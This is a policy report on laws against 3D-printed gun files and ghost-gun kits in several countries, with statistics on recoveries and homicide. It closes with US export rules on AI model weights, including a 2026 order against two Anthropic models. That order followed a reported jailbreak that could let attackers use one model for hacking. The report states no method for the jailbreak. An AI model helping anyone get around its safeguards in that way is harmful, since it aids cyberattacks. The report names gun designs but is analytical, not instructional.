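| New South Wales, since 2015 | Possessing a digital blueprint for a firearm | No intent to make a gun | 14 years |
| Australia (federal law), since 2026 | Accessing, sharing, seeking or possessing gunmaking material online | Recklessness about what the material is | 5 years |
| Canada, since 2023 | Possessing, accessing or distributing data for making guns | Purpose of making or trafficking guns, or knowledge that the data are meant for this | 10 years |
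| United Kingdom, 2025 act | Making, adapting, importing, possessing or supplying templates for printed guns | Circumstances that suggest use in serious crime | 5 years |

The Australian state of New South Wales has the harshest of these laws. Its *Firearms and Weapons Prohibition Legislation Amendment Act 2015* applies to anyone without a licence or permit to make the gun concerned. Possession includes controlling a file on someone else's computer, even outside the state, so online storage counts. Prosecutors do not have to prove any criminal plan, although Computerworld reported that the state's justice minister said the new provisions targeted criminals.

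New South Wales law allows a longer sentence for possessing a blueprint file for a gun than for possessing some guns. *Firearms and prohibited weapons offences*, a sentencing guide from the Judicial Commission of NSW, gives a maximum of 5 years for possessing an ordinary unlicensed rifle and 10 years for making one. For a pistol, the maximum is 14 years for possession and 20 years for manufacture. But magistrates hear blueprint cases unless the prosecutor chooses a higher court, and they can impose no more than two years for a single offence. The guide discusses no sentencing decisions on blueprints, though the offence is more than ten years old.

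Australia added national offences in January 2026, after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism (Firearms and Customs Laws) Act 2026* covers any material that gives instructions for making a gun or "supports or facilitates" making one, even if nobody could build a working gun from it. Sending someone a link to such material can be an offence. South Australia's own possession offence took effect on 19 February, according to South Australia Police's *New Legislation 3D Digital Blueprints for Firearms*, and carries up to 15 years in prison.

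Canada's law depends more on what the person intends. Section 102.1 of the *Criminal Code* covers data that can be used with a 3D printer or milling machine "for the purpose of manufacturing or trafficking" a gun without legal authority. That phrase could describe either what the data can do or why the person has them. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the offence was possession "for the purpose of trafficking", and this testimony supports the second reading. Distributing the data is an offence only if the person knows that the data are intended for illegal gunmaking or trafficking.

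Making a gun without permission was already a serious crime in Britain. But people could still legally possess and share gun files in January 2025, according to *Preet Kaur Gill's ghost gun blueprint ban to become law*, a statement from the MP who campaigned for the ban. The government put new offences covering these files in a border security bill, which became law on 2 December 2025, according to the UK Government's page on the *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025*. In the bill as introduced, the offences applied only when circumstances raised a reasonable suspicion that someone would use the file in a serious crime. Accused people could defend themselves by showing that they neither intended nor suspected this.

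Japan convicted an early maker of printed guns without a law against possessing gun files. In 2014 police arrested Yoshitomo Imura, a college employee who had shown his printed guns in online videos. That October a Yokohama court sentenced him to two years in prison for making guns. Japan's ordinary gun laws were enough because he had built the guns and publicised them himself.

### The FGC-9 and the Urutau

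Gun designers responded to strict laws with hybrids that need no regulated gun parts. The best known is a semi-automatic called the FGC-9, in which "FGC" stands for "Fuck Gun Control". Its designer, a German named Jacob Duygu, publicly presented himself as an opponent of racism, but Everytown cites research that traced racist, antisemitic and misogynistic posts to him.

The Urutau, released in August 2024, follows the same approach and is reportedly easier to build. Its designer lived in Brazil and could not test it himself, so he relied on volunteers, most of them in the United States. *Beyond the FGC-9* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2025) describes this as a way for contributors in different countries to take advantage of their local laws. A possession offence in Sydney or Montreal does little to stop a project organised this way.

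The designers did pay attention to the law. They released the Urutau with a manifesto that lists "Invulnerability to State Intervention" among its goals, and with advice on avoiding the police. Veilleux-Lepage thinks they probably added the advice because several countries had criminalised gun files and because journalists and researchers had begun to identify designers by name. The person who wrote the instructions also refused to include automatic fire, citing ITAR, which still covers automatic weapons. The automatic version was also unreliable, so the law was only one reason to leave it out.

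Both designs weaken controls on gun parts, but not on ammunition. Even according to the manifesto, no existing design is easy to make, beyond government control and as good as a factory gun all at once.

### Arrests and seizures

Police are finding more printed guns, though nobody has a complete count. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*, the study of media and police reports, found 186 police encounters with them worldwide between mid-2014 and August 2023, 110 of them in North America. According to Everytown, the study recorded 13 times as many in 2020–2022 as in the previous three years. An analysis by the researcher Rueben Dass covers more than 200 police recoveries over ten years and also shows a rapid rise after 2020. Many of the same cases probably appear in both, so the two totals can't be added together.

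These counts depend on what police announce and journalists report. Interest in printed guns has grown, so some of the increase may come from better reporting. A thirteenfold rise is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the totals are still tiny compared with the number of ordinary guns police seize.

Most of the incidents involve making, selling or possessing guns, and few involve firing one. Voce and Morgan (2026), in *The availability and purchase of digital firearms products among online Australians*, note that organised crime groups have not fully adopted printed guns, although police have seized some from Australian motorcycle gangs. In October 2025 Australian authorities seized 281 homemade and printed guns or gun parts in joint operations. Queensland police also recovered a printed gun allegedly linked to an attempted murder in which a man was shot in the head.

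The largest criminal case that Veilleux-Lepage describes was in Finland, where police arrested more than 100 people in 2021 after finding a gun workshop in a warehouse in Tampere. Printed FGC-9s reportedly sold for about €2,500 each. Buyers at that price apparently want a finished gun, not a project, so one skilled maker can supply many people who never download a file.

Extremists account for a smaller share of cases. Veilleux-Lepage cites a study that found 35 incidents worldwide involving right-wing extremists, some of whom wanted the guns as ideological symbols or hoped to sell them. In November 2021 Swedish police arrested Jim Holmgren, a 25-year-old white nationalist. According to his indictment, he had tried to make several printed guns, including an FGC-9 and an early version of the Urutau. Police also found 50 tonnes of explosive ingredients on his farm, though some belonged to a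 neighbour. In Myanmar, rebels fighting the military government have used printed guns in ambushes to capture better weapons. Most counts of arrests would not include this use, though it may be the most extensive use of printed guns in combat.

### How prosecutions began

South Australia's police said the state's proposed possession offence would "enable early intervention", according to the South Australian Government's *Tough penalties for possessing 3D printed firearm blueprints under proposed laws*. Prosecutions elsewhere in Australia and in Canada partly support this claim.

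| Case | What started the inquiry | What police reported finding |
|---|---|---|
| Orange, New South Wales, 2021 | Imported gun components | Blueprint on a phone |
| Pascal Tribout, Quebec, 2024 | Records of imports and exports | 13 printers and non-working gun parts |
| Joseph Bowser, Nova Scotia, 2024 | Gun part intercepted in the post | Evidence that he was making printed guns |
| Katoomba, New South Wales, 2026 | Report from border officials | Gun parts, ammunition and digital blueprints |

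The Orange case comes closest to what the supporters intend. Counter-terrorism police were investigating a man accused of supporting violent extremism, and the Australian Federal Police's *Man charged by NSW JCTT for possessing plans for firearms* (2021) describes a charge based on the blueprint alone. The offence let police bring a serious charge without waiting for him to make a gun.

Tribout was the first person convicted under Canada's law. He had posted dozens of racist, antisemitic and conspiracy messages and exchanged messages with an undercover officer. The gun parts in his home did not work and did not meet the legal definition of a firearm (CTV News, *Quebec man sentenced to 5 years for spreading hate speech about Jews*). The data offence looks useful in such a case, although he also pleaded guilty to attempting to manufacture guns, which didn't depend on the new law. The judge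 sentenced him to four years on the gun-related charges and one for promoting hatred (The Algemeiner, *Canadian Receives 5 Years in Prison for Online Antisemitism, 3D Printing Guns*).

The data charge mattered less against Bowser, because prosecutors could have sent him to prison without the file. The Canada Border Services Agency's *CBSA seizure leads to six-year jail sentence for Nova Scotia man* (2026) reports that a court sentenced him in January 2026 to six years for offences that included three counts of manufacturing and three of possessing a gun despite a court order against it.

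All four inquiries began with goods or reports from the border, not with a download. The file offence gave prosecutors another charge, but controls on physical goods led police to the suspects. Designs like the FGC-9 could make suspects harder to find this way, since people can build them without ordering anything a customs officer would recognise as a gun part. Tribout's case is somewhat reassuring, because the suspicious items on his list included metal tubes and printer plastic as well as trigger units.

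In these cases, police intervened before someone finished a gun or made more, but this does not show that they prevented an attack. Neither Tribout nor Bowser was convicted of planning one. There are also only four cases, all of which authorities chose to publicise, so they are little guide to how often police find a file but no other wrongdoing.

Ordinary gun laws already cover the later stages of making a gun. A British court sentenced David Biddell-Portman to five years for making two printed guns, including an FGC-9, before Britain passed its template law. He said he had acted out of curiosity and never meant to create a working weapon. A possession offence therefore adds most between downloading a file and making something that counts as a gun or a clear attempt at one. That period may be only a few days for someone who already has the equipment.

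### Who has the files

It is unclear whether the threat of prison reduces downloads. Voce and Morgan surveyed 9,951 Australian internet users in late 2024, when possession had been illegal in New South Wales for nine years but was not a federal crime. Only 1.1% said that they or someone they knew had ever bought or traded gun files. The survey cannot show whether the law deterred anyone, because it did not compare states with and without a ban, and its question about buying and trading would miss people who downloaded free files.

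About 21% of those 114 people reported contact with the criminal justice system as adults, compared with 9% of those who answered no. Nearly 10% said they owned a gun without a licence, compared with 0.2%. Voce and Morgan see these differences as a reason to strengthen the law, but add that restrictions on downloading will work only if online platforms help.

These figures are less reliable than they look. A respondent may have reported a friend's purchase but their own criminal record. The survey also used volunteers from online panels, where a few careless people who tick every unusual answer could inflate both the 1.1% and its apparent link with crime. Even if the figures are taken at face value, nearly four-fifths of the group reported no adult contact with the justice system, and a ban on simple possession would cover them too.

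Some people who possess gun files may be collectors, film fans or hobbyists who like to see how things work. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Sydney Man Faces Prison over 3D Printed Replica Firearms* describes a man who printed replicas of guns from the television series *Stargate* and the video game *Halo*. The prosecutor doubted that he was doing it "for love". In New South Wales, a companion offence with the same 14-year maximum covers blueprints for prohibited weapons, which include crossbows and handcuffs.

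The state gives curious people little protection. Accused people can defend themselves by proving that they did not know and could not reasonably have known they had the file, or that it arrived unsolicited and they took reasonable steps to get rid of it. Researchers need written approval from the attorney general. The act also has a "public benefit" defence, but it covers only law enforcement, compliance monitoring and the administration of justice, and the person's motives are irrelevant. A journalist who downloads a file to check whether a website offers files for working guns has no obvious defence.

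Australian federal law is more lenient toward researchers. It exempts reasonable conduct for scientific, academic or historical research and doesn't require prior approval, though defendants must point to some evidence that the exemption applies. It has no separate exemption for journalism. A criminologist in Sydney could qualify for the federal exemption and still need the attorney general's permission under state law.

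Canada's approach seems better. Its purpose requirement protects people who only want to look at a design, and prosecutors still convicted Tribout and Bowser, since the printers, parts and online messages in such cases also help show what the person intended. The requirement would make it harder to convict a dangerous person who has a file but has not yet bought anything or told anyone about a plan. But police rarely find such people, because the inquiries that led to these charges started with purchases.

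## Whether the gun rules reduced crime

The evidence is strongest for the rules on gun kits. After the federal rule and several state laws took effect in 2022, police in many cities began finding fewer ghost guns. It is much less clear that fewer shootings followed. Nobody has published a study that measures how possession laws, export controls or bans on distributing files affect crime.

### The federal count

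Police requests to trace ghost guns nearly always fail, but ATF keeps a record of them. It counted 1,629 suspected ghost guns in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, roughly a 17-fold rise. In June 2026, ABC News still cited the 2023 total and noted that the federal figures did not show how many of the guns were 3D-printed.

ATF's total includes loose frames, silencers and conversion devices as well as finished guns. ATF has separate figures for conversion devices from 2019 onwards, so the last column below leaves them out.

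| Year | All suspected ghost guns traced | Conversion devices | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | no figure | no figure |
| 2018 | 2,648 | no figure | no figure |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

The overall total rose by less than 1% in 2023, the smallest yearly increase on record. The Trace took this as a sign that regulation was reversing the surge. Without conversion devices, the count fell by 11%, which supports that reading. But the 11% figure is rough because ATF's data are inconsistent. Its yearly series has 8,740 conversion devices for 2022 and 2023 together, while its breakdown by type has only 6,296 machine guns, machine-gun parts and conversion devices combined.

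A few unusual seizures can probably distort the total too. ATF traced 17 ghost guns from North Dakota in the five years to 2021 and 998 in the next two. Nearly all of the 998 must have been conversion devices, since ATF counted 980 of those in the state between 2019 and 2023.

The federal count also misses many guns. It omits buybacks and guns that people hand in, according to The Trace, and police do not submit every gun they find. *Ghost guns* (Wintemute, 2021) cites an ATF estimate that police recovered more than 10,000 ghost guns in 2019, compared with 5,926 in the traced series. The gap is smaller in New York. *Privately Made Firearms and Ghost Guns* (Rockefeller Institute, 2022) gives state police-intelligence figures that add up to 1,052 recoveries from 2018 to 2021, while ATF traced 952 from New York over a period one year longer.

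Police have become better at recognising ghost guns, partly through ATF training, so the trend is less reliable than it would be if they had always missed the same share. If, for illustration, police recognised and reported three times as large a share of ghost guns in 2023 as in 2017, the real increase would be a little under sixfold. Better reporting can also hide a decline. If the reported share grew by a tenth between 2022 and 2023, the real number would have fallen by about 8% even though the reported total was nearly flat. Nobody knows the real shares, so the federal series is good evidence of a large rise before 2022 but poor evidence of what happened afterwards.

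A trace also doesn't mean that anyone fired the gun. About three-quarters of the traces in 2022 and 2023 were for weapon possession, possession by a felon, other weapon offences, or "firearm under investigation". ATF connected the 92,702 ghost guns traced between 2017 and 2023 with about 1,692 homicide-related offences, including attempts, and 4,106 other violent crimes, a category that includes burglary and arson. According to Everytown (2026), ghost guns made up 4% of all crime guns ATF traced in those years.

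### California's decline

More than half of the ghost guns that ATF traced between 2017 and 2021 came from California. *California's Fight Against the Ghost Gun Crisis* (2024), by the state's Office of Gun Violence Prevention, reports that California police recovered three ghost guns in 2013, 1,572 in 2019 and nearly 11,000 in 2021. By 2023, ghost gun recoveries had fallen 23% from their 2021 peak, while recoveries of guns with serial numbers had fallen only 1.7%.

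This comparison is the most useful one in the official statistics because a general fall in crime, or less active policing, should have reduced recoveries of both kinds of gun. The much larger fall in ghost gun recoveries suggests that something specifically affected the supply of ghost guns or the demand for them. Police priorities could still account for some of the fall. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* suggests that enforcement of a 2019 registration law may have inflated the earlier rise in recoveries. If so, any later easing of enforcement would exaggerate the fall.

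The timing also suggests that the kit rules helped, though the match is imperfect. California's main kit law took effect on 30 June 2022 and the federal rule on 24 August, and the largest quarterly drop in recoveries came between the third and fourth quarters of that year. But recoveries had peaked in mid-2021, before either rule took effect. By then, Los Angeles had already sued the kit maker Polymer80, and the unusual conditions of the pandemic were easing. The state and federal rules also started less than two months apart, which makes their effects hard to separate, as Newman (2025) points out in *Tracking the Untraceable*, a Duke University student paper.

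The federal figures for California are less encouraging. ATF traced 21,123 ghost guns from the state in 2022 and 2023 combined. The state's own figures imply a total of no more than about 19,400, even if recoveries in 2022 had equalled the 2021 peak. Conversion devices cannot explain the difference, because ATF traced only 305 of them from California in five years. The 23% fall is the state's best estimate, but the federal figures suggest that the actual fall may have been smaller.

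California's 2018 serial-number requirement did not restrict most kit sales. By the end of 2023, the state had received serial-number applications for 7,784 guns, while police had recovered 37,064 ghost guns. The requirement may have discouraged some people, but it did not stop the surge in ghost guns.

### City counts after 2022

Several other cities recorded declines in the first full year of the federal rule. The figures below come from The Trace (2024).

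| City | Ghost guns recovered, 2022 | Ghost guns recovered, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 575 | 526 |
| Washington, D.C. | 500 | 407 |
| New York | 436 | 400 |
| Oakland | 354 | 305 |
| San Francisco | 224 | 195 |
| Boston | 104 | 86 |
| Newark | 64 | 39 |
| Hartford | 58 | 37 |
| Pittsburgh | 54 | 21 |
| Total | 2,369 | 2,016 |

The combined total for these nine cities fell 15%, and Baltimore's fell more. Baltimore police found about a dozen ghost guns in 2018, according to ABC News, and The Trace gives totals of 516 for 2022 and 347 for 2023. The Trace calls this a 25% decline, but its totals imply 33%.

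The cities are not a random sample. New York, Philadelphia and Baltimore gave their numbers to The Trace, which had asked a dozen police departments and found that several did not track ghost guns. The other seven in the table appeared in a legal brief filed in support of the rule at the Supreme Court. A city where recoveries were still rising would have had little reason to contribute its figures to that brief. There are also no cities without the rule to compare these with, since it applied everywhere.

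Some declines took longer. In San Diego County, police recovered 207 ghost guns in 2022, 210 in 2023 and 129 in 2024, according to the Times of San Diego (2025). The county credited a combination of police work, lawsuits and community programmes. A delay is to be expected from a rule on sales, because people keep the guns they already have. Court documents suggest that a single company sold more than 200,000 kits into California in about six years, and criminals can keep buying and stealing guns made from them long after the company stops shipping.

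Police recoveries of Polymer80's guns offer a more specific test of the rules. The company made more than 88% of the identifiable ghost guns that police recovered at crime scenes between 2017 and 2021. In 17 cities that gave Everytown five years of data, recoveries of its guns rose from zero in 2017 to 757 in 2021. In a different group of cities, Everytown (2025) found that recoveries fell 43% between 2022 and 2024. Recoveries of all crime guns were also falling, so the whole decline cannot be attributed to the rules. Polymer80 also faced lawsuits and state bans before it closed, so the effect of the federal rule cannot be separated from theirs.

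The federal rule still let any lawful owner buy a kit after a background check, yet the kit companies' sales dropped sharply. David Pucino of Giffords concludes that many buyers had wanted to avoid the check and the serial number, and that a significant part of this demand came from traffickers. That is plausible, but some hobbyists may have disliked the extra trouble or the loss of privacy.

*Privately made firearm in the US* (Fletcher, Azrael and Miller, 2026) gives some direct evidence about buyers from a December 2024 national survey of 4,059 gun owners, 138 of whom had at least one homemade gun. Among those who had acquired their latest homemade gun within the previous two years, 67% (95% confidence interval 49% to 82%) reported a background check, compared with 45% (34% to 57%) of those who had acquired theirs earlier. The difference is barely statistically significant.

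Serial numbers were also more common on the recent guns (69% against 54%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison covers 40 recent owners and 91 earlier ones, which Fletcher and colleagues acknowledge is too few to test the federal rule itself. Their result is what one would expect if the rule were working, but about a third of recent owners still reported no check. People who bought a gun for a crime are probably less willing to answer such a survey, so the results apply more to ordinary owners than to traffickers.

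### Printed guns and conversion devices

Kit guns account for most of the decline. Police are finding more printed guns, although the numbers are still small. In 20 cities with five years of data, recoveries rose from 32 in 2020 to 325 in 2024, or about 16 per city, according to Michigan Public (2025). Some of the increase is probably due to better recognition, because a few years ago many officers would not have recorded how a frame was made.

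There is no national count of printed guns found in crimes. ATF changed its tracing form in August 2024 to make printed guns easier for police to record, so future figures may jump partly because of the new form. Fletcher and colleagues estimate that printed guns make up 16% of the roughly 10 million homemade guns that American adults own. This figure cannot be used to estimate the share in crime, since hobbyists and criminals may choose different guns.

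Some printed guns have caused harm. Police say that the gunman who killed UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Brian Thompson, in New York in 2024 probably used one. Everytown reports that prosecutors in Des Moines charged a 16-year-old with attempted murder over a shooting with a printed gun. A 2021 case in Wisconsin bears on the old warnings about metal detectors. Officers found a working .22 calibre printed pistol in the home of a man with a felony conviction who traded homemade guns for methamphetamine. When ATF tested the pistol, an approved airport detector missed it. This was the first documented police seizure of a working printed gun that such a detector missed, and it came eight years after the Liberator's release.

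Recoveries of conversion devices have also risen sharply. ATF traced nearly nine times as many in 2023 as in 2019, though the dip to 148 in 2020 suggests that early reporting was erratic. Recoveries of "Glock switches", the devices for Glock-style pistols, have risen sevenfold since 2020 across 17 cities, according to Everytown. Recoveries rose despite the federal ban on unlicensed possession, but they might have risen even more without it. ATF's figures also combine printed devices with those made in other ways, so they cannot show how much of the increase came from downloaded files.

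### Whether buyers switched

Everytown believes that people who want to avoid the law are replacing kits with printed frames. The trends fit this explanation, since kits declined as a source of guns while printing grew. But printing was also becoming cheaper and the designs were improving, so printed guns would probably have spread even without the kit rules.

The size of the two changes suggests that printing has replaced only part of the lost supply. California's 23% decline amounts to roughly 2,500 fewer ghost guns a year, while the 20 cities in the printed-gun data added fewer than 300 a year between 2020 and 2024. These figures cover different places and periods, so one can't be subtracted from the other. California's total also includes any printed guns that police identified as ghost guns, so its decline already accounts for some switching to printed guns.

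Buyers could instead have switched to ordinary guns, by stealing them or asking someone else to buy them. California's figures show no obvious switch. If everyone behind the missing 2,500 ghost guns had switched to guns with serial numbers, recoveries of those guns would have risen by about 5%, other things being equal. They fell slightly, but violence was falling across the country, which may have hidden some switching.

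Young people might be especially likely to look for another source, because federal law bars licensed dealers from selling handguns to anyone under 21. In ATF's traces, people under 25 made up 33% of ghost-gun possessors whose age police knew up to 2021, and 39% in 2022 and 2023. The kit rules had not reduced their share by then. But the figures don't distinguish between old kit guns, printed guns and conversion devices, so they can't establish whether young people turned to another source.

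A better study would follow the same would-be buyers before and after a rule, or compare how police say each recovered gun was made, but nobody has published one. *Ghost guns and crime* (De Biasi, Braga and colleagues, 2024) reported that very little was known about which types of ghost gun police were finding or which crimes the guns were connected with.

### Effects on homicide and suicide

Newman's paper is the only study we found that estimates how state ghost-gun laws affected homicides. It covers 2013 to 2023 in nine states that passed laws requiring serial numbers or background checks for gun parts: California, Connecticut, Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, Nevada, New Jersey, New York and Washington. Newman compared homicide rates before and after each law, using a statistical model that accounts for lasting differences between the states and for changes that affected all of them in the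 same year.

| Outcome | Change per 100,000 people a year | 95% confidence interval | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun homicides | −1.28 | −2.40 to −0.15 | −30% |
| Homicides without a gun | +0.22 | +0.03 to +0.40 | +14% |
| All homicides | −1.07 | −2.14 to 0.00 | −18% |

Newman calls the first result strong evidence that the laws reduced gun homicide, and suggests that a few killers may have switched to other weapons. Leaving out Nevada, where the rates varied a lot from year to year, increased the estimated fall in gun homicides to 36%.

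A 30% reduction is too large to believe. Ghost guns were about 4% of traced crime guns nationally. Even in California at the 2021 peak, they were only about 18% of the guns that police recovered from homicides. Removing every ghost gun would not have cut gun homicides by 30%, even if no killer had found another gun. Newman recognises the problem and considers the smallest reduction in the confidence interval, about 4%, more credible. A fall of that size is possible, but Newman chose the figure because it sounds reasonable, not because the study measured it.

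The study's design probably explains much of the oversized result. Every state in the sample eventually passed a law, so the model has no comparison group that never had one. New Jersey, Connecticut and Washington acted in 2018 or 2019, and the other six waited until late 2021 or 2022. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what happened in those three states during the national surge in homicide in 2020 and 2021. If killings rose less there for some other reason, the difference would appear as an effect of the laws. The usual calculation of uncertainty is also unreliable with only nine states, and the true intervals are probably wider.

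Newman's separate analysis of California also gives little support for a large effect. If ghost guns had been driving gun homicide, California's rate should have risen relative to the national rate as the guns spread between 2017 and 2021. Instead, this relative rate fell until 2019 and then rose slightly. It fell again between 2022 and 2023, which is consistent with the kit rules helping, but the federal rule was affecting other states at the same time.

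MindSite News' *Ghost Guns, Made at Home on 3-D Printers* (2026) describes a California study that found an association between ghost-gun recoveries and gun suicides, but no statistical difference in homicides. A background check or waiting period can delay somebody in a crisis, which could explain the link with suicide. But the study looked at how common the guns were and did not test whether a law reduced deaths. Recoveries also depend on how actively police look for guns.

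The national fall in violence makes any effect of the rules hard to see. ATF reports double-digit drops in homicide in many large cities in 2023 and a 17.5% fall in murder in preliminary figures for 2024. The shrinking supply of ghost guns may have contributed, as The Trace suggests, but it cannot have contributed much. If ghost guns accounted for 4% of gun murders, and the kit rules prevented half of those murders without any killers switching to other guns, gun murders would fall by 2%. That would be worthwhile for a rule that bans no product, but it would be undetectable in the national totals because murder was falling many times faster for other reasons.

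### The evidence for each measure

Researchers would find it even harder to detect the effect of a rule aimed only at gun files. Police recovered 325 printed guns in 20 cities in 2024. If those guns were connected with homicide offences at the same rate as the ghost guns ATF traced, they would account for about six such offences, including attempts. A law that prevented all six would save lives, but the effect would not show up in those cities' homicide rates.

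The lack of a study therefore does not show that a measure failed. Some measures are also too new to judge, such as Colorado's recent ban on unlicensed gun printing, listed by Giffords, and the printer-blocking requirements in New York and California, which have not yet started. In the table, "strength" means how well the evidence supports an effect, not how large the effect might be.

| Measure | Target | Evidence on access | Evidence on harm | Strength: access / harm |
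|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal export controls | Public posting of gun files | Kept one publisher's files off its own site for years; copies circulated elsewhere | No study | Moderate for that site, weak overall / none |
| State bans on distributing files | People who publish or send files | One publisher screens customers and another says it stopped new releases; older files stayed online | No study | Weak / none |
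| Removal by file-sharing sites | Files on general websites | Fewer gun files on Thingiverse; other sites still offer them | No study | Weak / none |
| Printer blocking | New 3D printers and cutting machines | None until the sales bans begin | None yet | None / none |
| Federal kit rule | Sellers of kits and unfinished frames | Fewer ghost guns in many cities; more recent owners report background checks | No study isolates the rule | Moderate / none |
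| State laws on kits and serial numbers | Sellers, makers and owners | California recoveries fell 23%, against 1.7% for serialised guns | One nine-state study found fewer gun homicides, but the estimate is implausibly large | Moderate / weak |
| Lawsuits against kit makers | Individual companies | Polymer80 closed, and recoveries of its guns fell 43%; other rules applied at the same time | No study | Moderate / none |
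| Bans on possessing gun files | People who have the files | Some prosecutions; one Australian survey with no comparison between states | No study | Very weak / none |
| Federal ban on unlicensed conversion devices | People who make, sell or own them | Recoveries rose sharply; nobody has estimated the number without a ban | No study separates printed devices | None / none |

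## United States rules on releasing AI model weights, 2025 and 2026

The Commerce Department keeps some gun files under export control even after someone posts them online, under 15 CFR 734.7(c). Its first export rule on AI model weights, from January 2025, included no similar provision and left published weights uncontrolled. The department abandoned the rule four months later, before anyone had to comply. In June 2026 it used export law against two hosted models, and their developer responded by shutting them down worldwide.

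### ECCN 4E091

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned AI chips, but it also added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, to the department's list of controlled items. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025).

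In the preamble to its rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS said it expected more capable models to help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and to support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. These were forecasts, like the State Department's warnings about the Liberator. BIS could not easily measure such dangers directly, so it used the amount of computation as what it called "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). But a developer who trains more efficiently can build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold.

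A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country. BIS would normally approve licences for companies based in 18 allied countries and territories and refuse the rest. An exception let many American and allied companies skip the application if they stored the weights securely. Among other precautions, they had to limit how fast data could leave the machines holding the weights, so that a thief could not quickly copy them.

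| Model | Licence needed to export the weights |
|---|---|
| Closed, trained with fewer than 10^26 operations | No |
| Closed, above the threshold, and trained with at least as many operations as the largest published model | Yes, unless an exception applied |
| Closed, above the threshold, but trained with fewer operations than the largest published model | No |
| Published, of any size | No |
| Modified version of a published model | No, unless the extra training was very large |

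The third row made the threshold rise as open-weight models grew. If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the controls would no longer have applied to any closed model trained with fewer. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a more powerful one was free. The provision had no effect at first because no known open-weight model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025).

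ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* puts the limit on extra training, shown in the last row, at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever is higher. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far fewer, so almost anyone adapting a published model could ignore the rule.

### Why Commerce left published weights out

According to ArentFox Schiff's lawyers, the legal reason for excluding open-weight models was the EAR's exemption for published material. Commerce also gave a policy reason in a passage of the rule quoted by Gomes, stating that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models".

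The policy reason probably mattered more. Commerce had already narrowed the published exemption for gun files in 2020, so it knew how to write a similar exception for weights. That would have raised free-speech objections, but the gun-file exception had raised them too. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) describes the exclusion as the government's "present assessment" of risks and benefits, which left room for a later administration to decide differently.

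Because of the exclusion, an American developer could have posted a controlled model's weights online for everyone without a licence, even though sending them to one company in Brazil would have required a licence that BIS would probably have refused. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also stated that its security conditions for overseas data centres did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

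The exclusion of open weights makes more sense if the main worry was theft. Companies that spend heavily to build the most advanced models usually want to sell access to them, so Commerce could expect the most dangerous weights to stay private unless someone stole them. King & Spalding noted in January 2025 that closed models had historically been more advanced than open ones. The exclusion would become riskier if open models caught up.

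### The rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. It gave no separate reason for dropping the control on weights.

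The announcement did not formally repeal the rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) notes that BIS told its staff not to enforce it and planned to publish a formal notice and a replacement later. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) still described ECCN 4E091 as "currently not enforced" in June 2026, while other lawyers call it rescinded. Either way, when the administration decided to restrict a model that month, it had no working rule on weights to apply.

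### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 BIS sent a confidential letter to the American AI company Anthropic. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting foreign nationals use its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, wherever they were, including inside the United States.

The administration had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might let attackers use Fable 5 for hacking. According to Reddie, the information came from an Amazon researcher and reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Anthropic said the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months. If so, the order left those models open to the jailbreak, although a more capable model could be more dangerous once its safeguards failed.

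Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe the order as a first, because earlier American export controls had covered the chips that train AI models and not a model itself. ECCN 4E091 had earlier set export controls on AI models, but nobody ever had to comply with it.

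As with Defense Distributed's gun files, a rule about foreigners also cut off Americans' access. People could still find copies of the Liberator files elsewhere, but Anthropic's users had no copy of Fable 5 and could use it only while Anthropic ran it.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis "novel and uncertain". BIS had used its power to tell a single company privately that a particular transaction needs a licence. It cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter identified no military-intelligence use of the models. BIS also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

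The harder problem is deciding what counts as an "export". Sending a model's weights to a customer abroad fairly clearly counts, because the customer receives the technology itself. But somebody in Paris who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, and the weights stay on the provider's computers.

Like ITAR, the EAR treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably receives such a release, but an ordinary user probably does not. BIS stated in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

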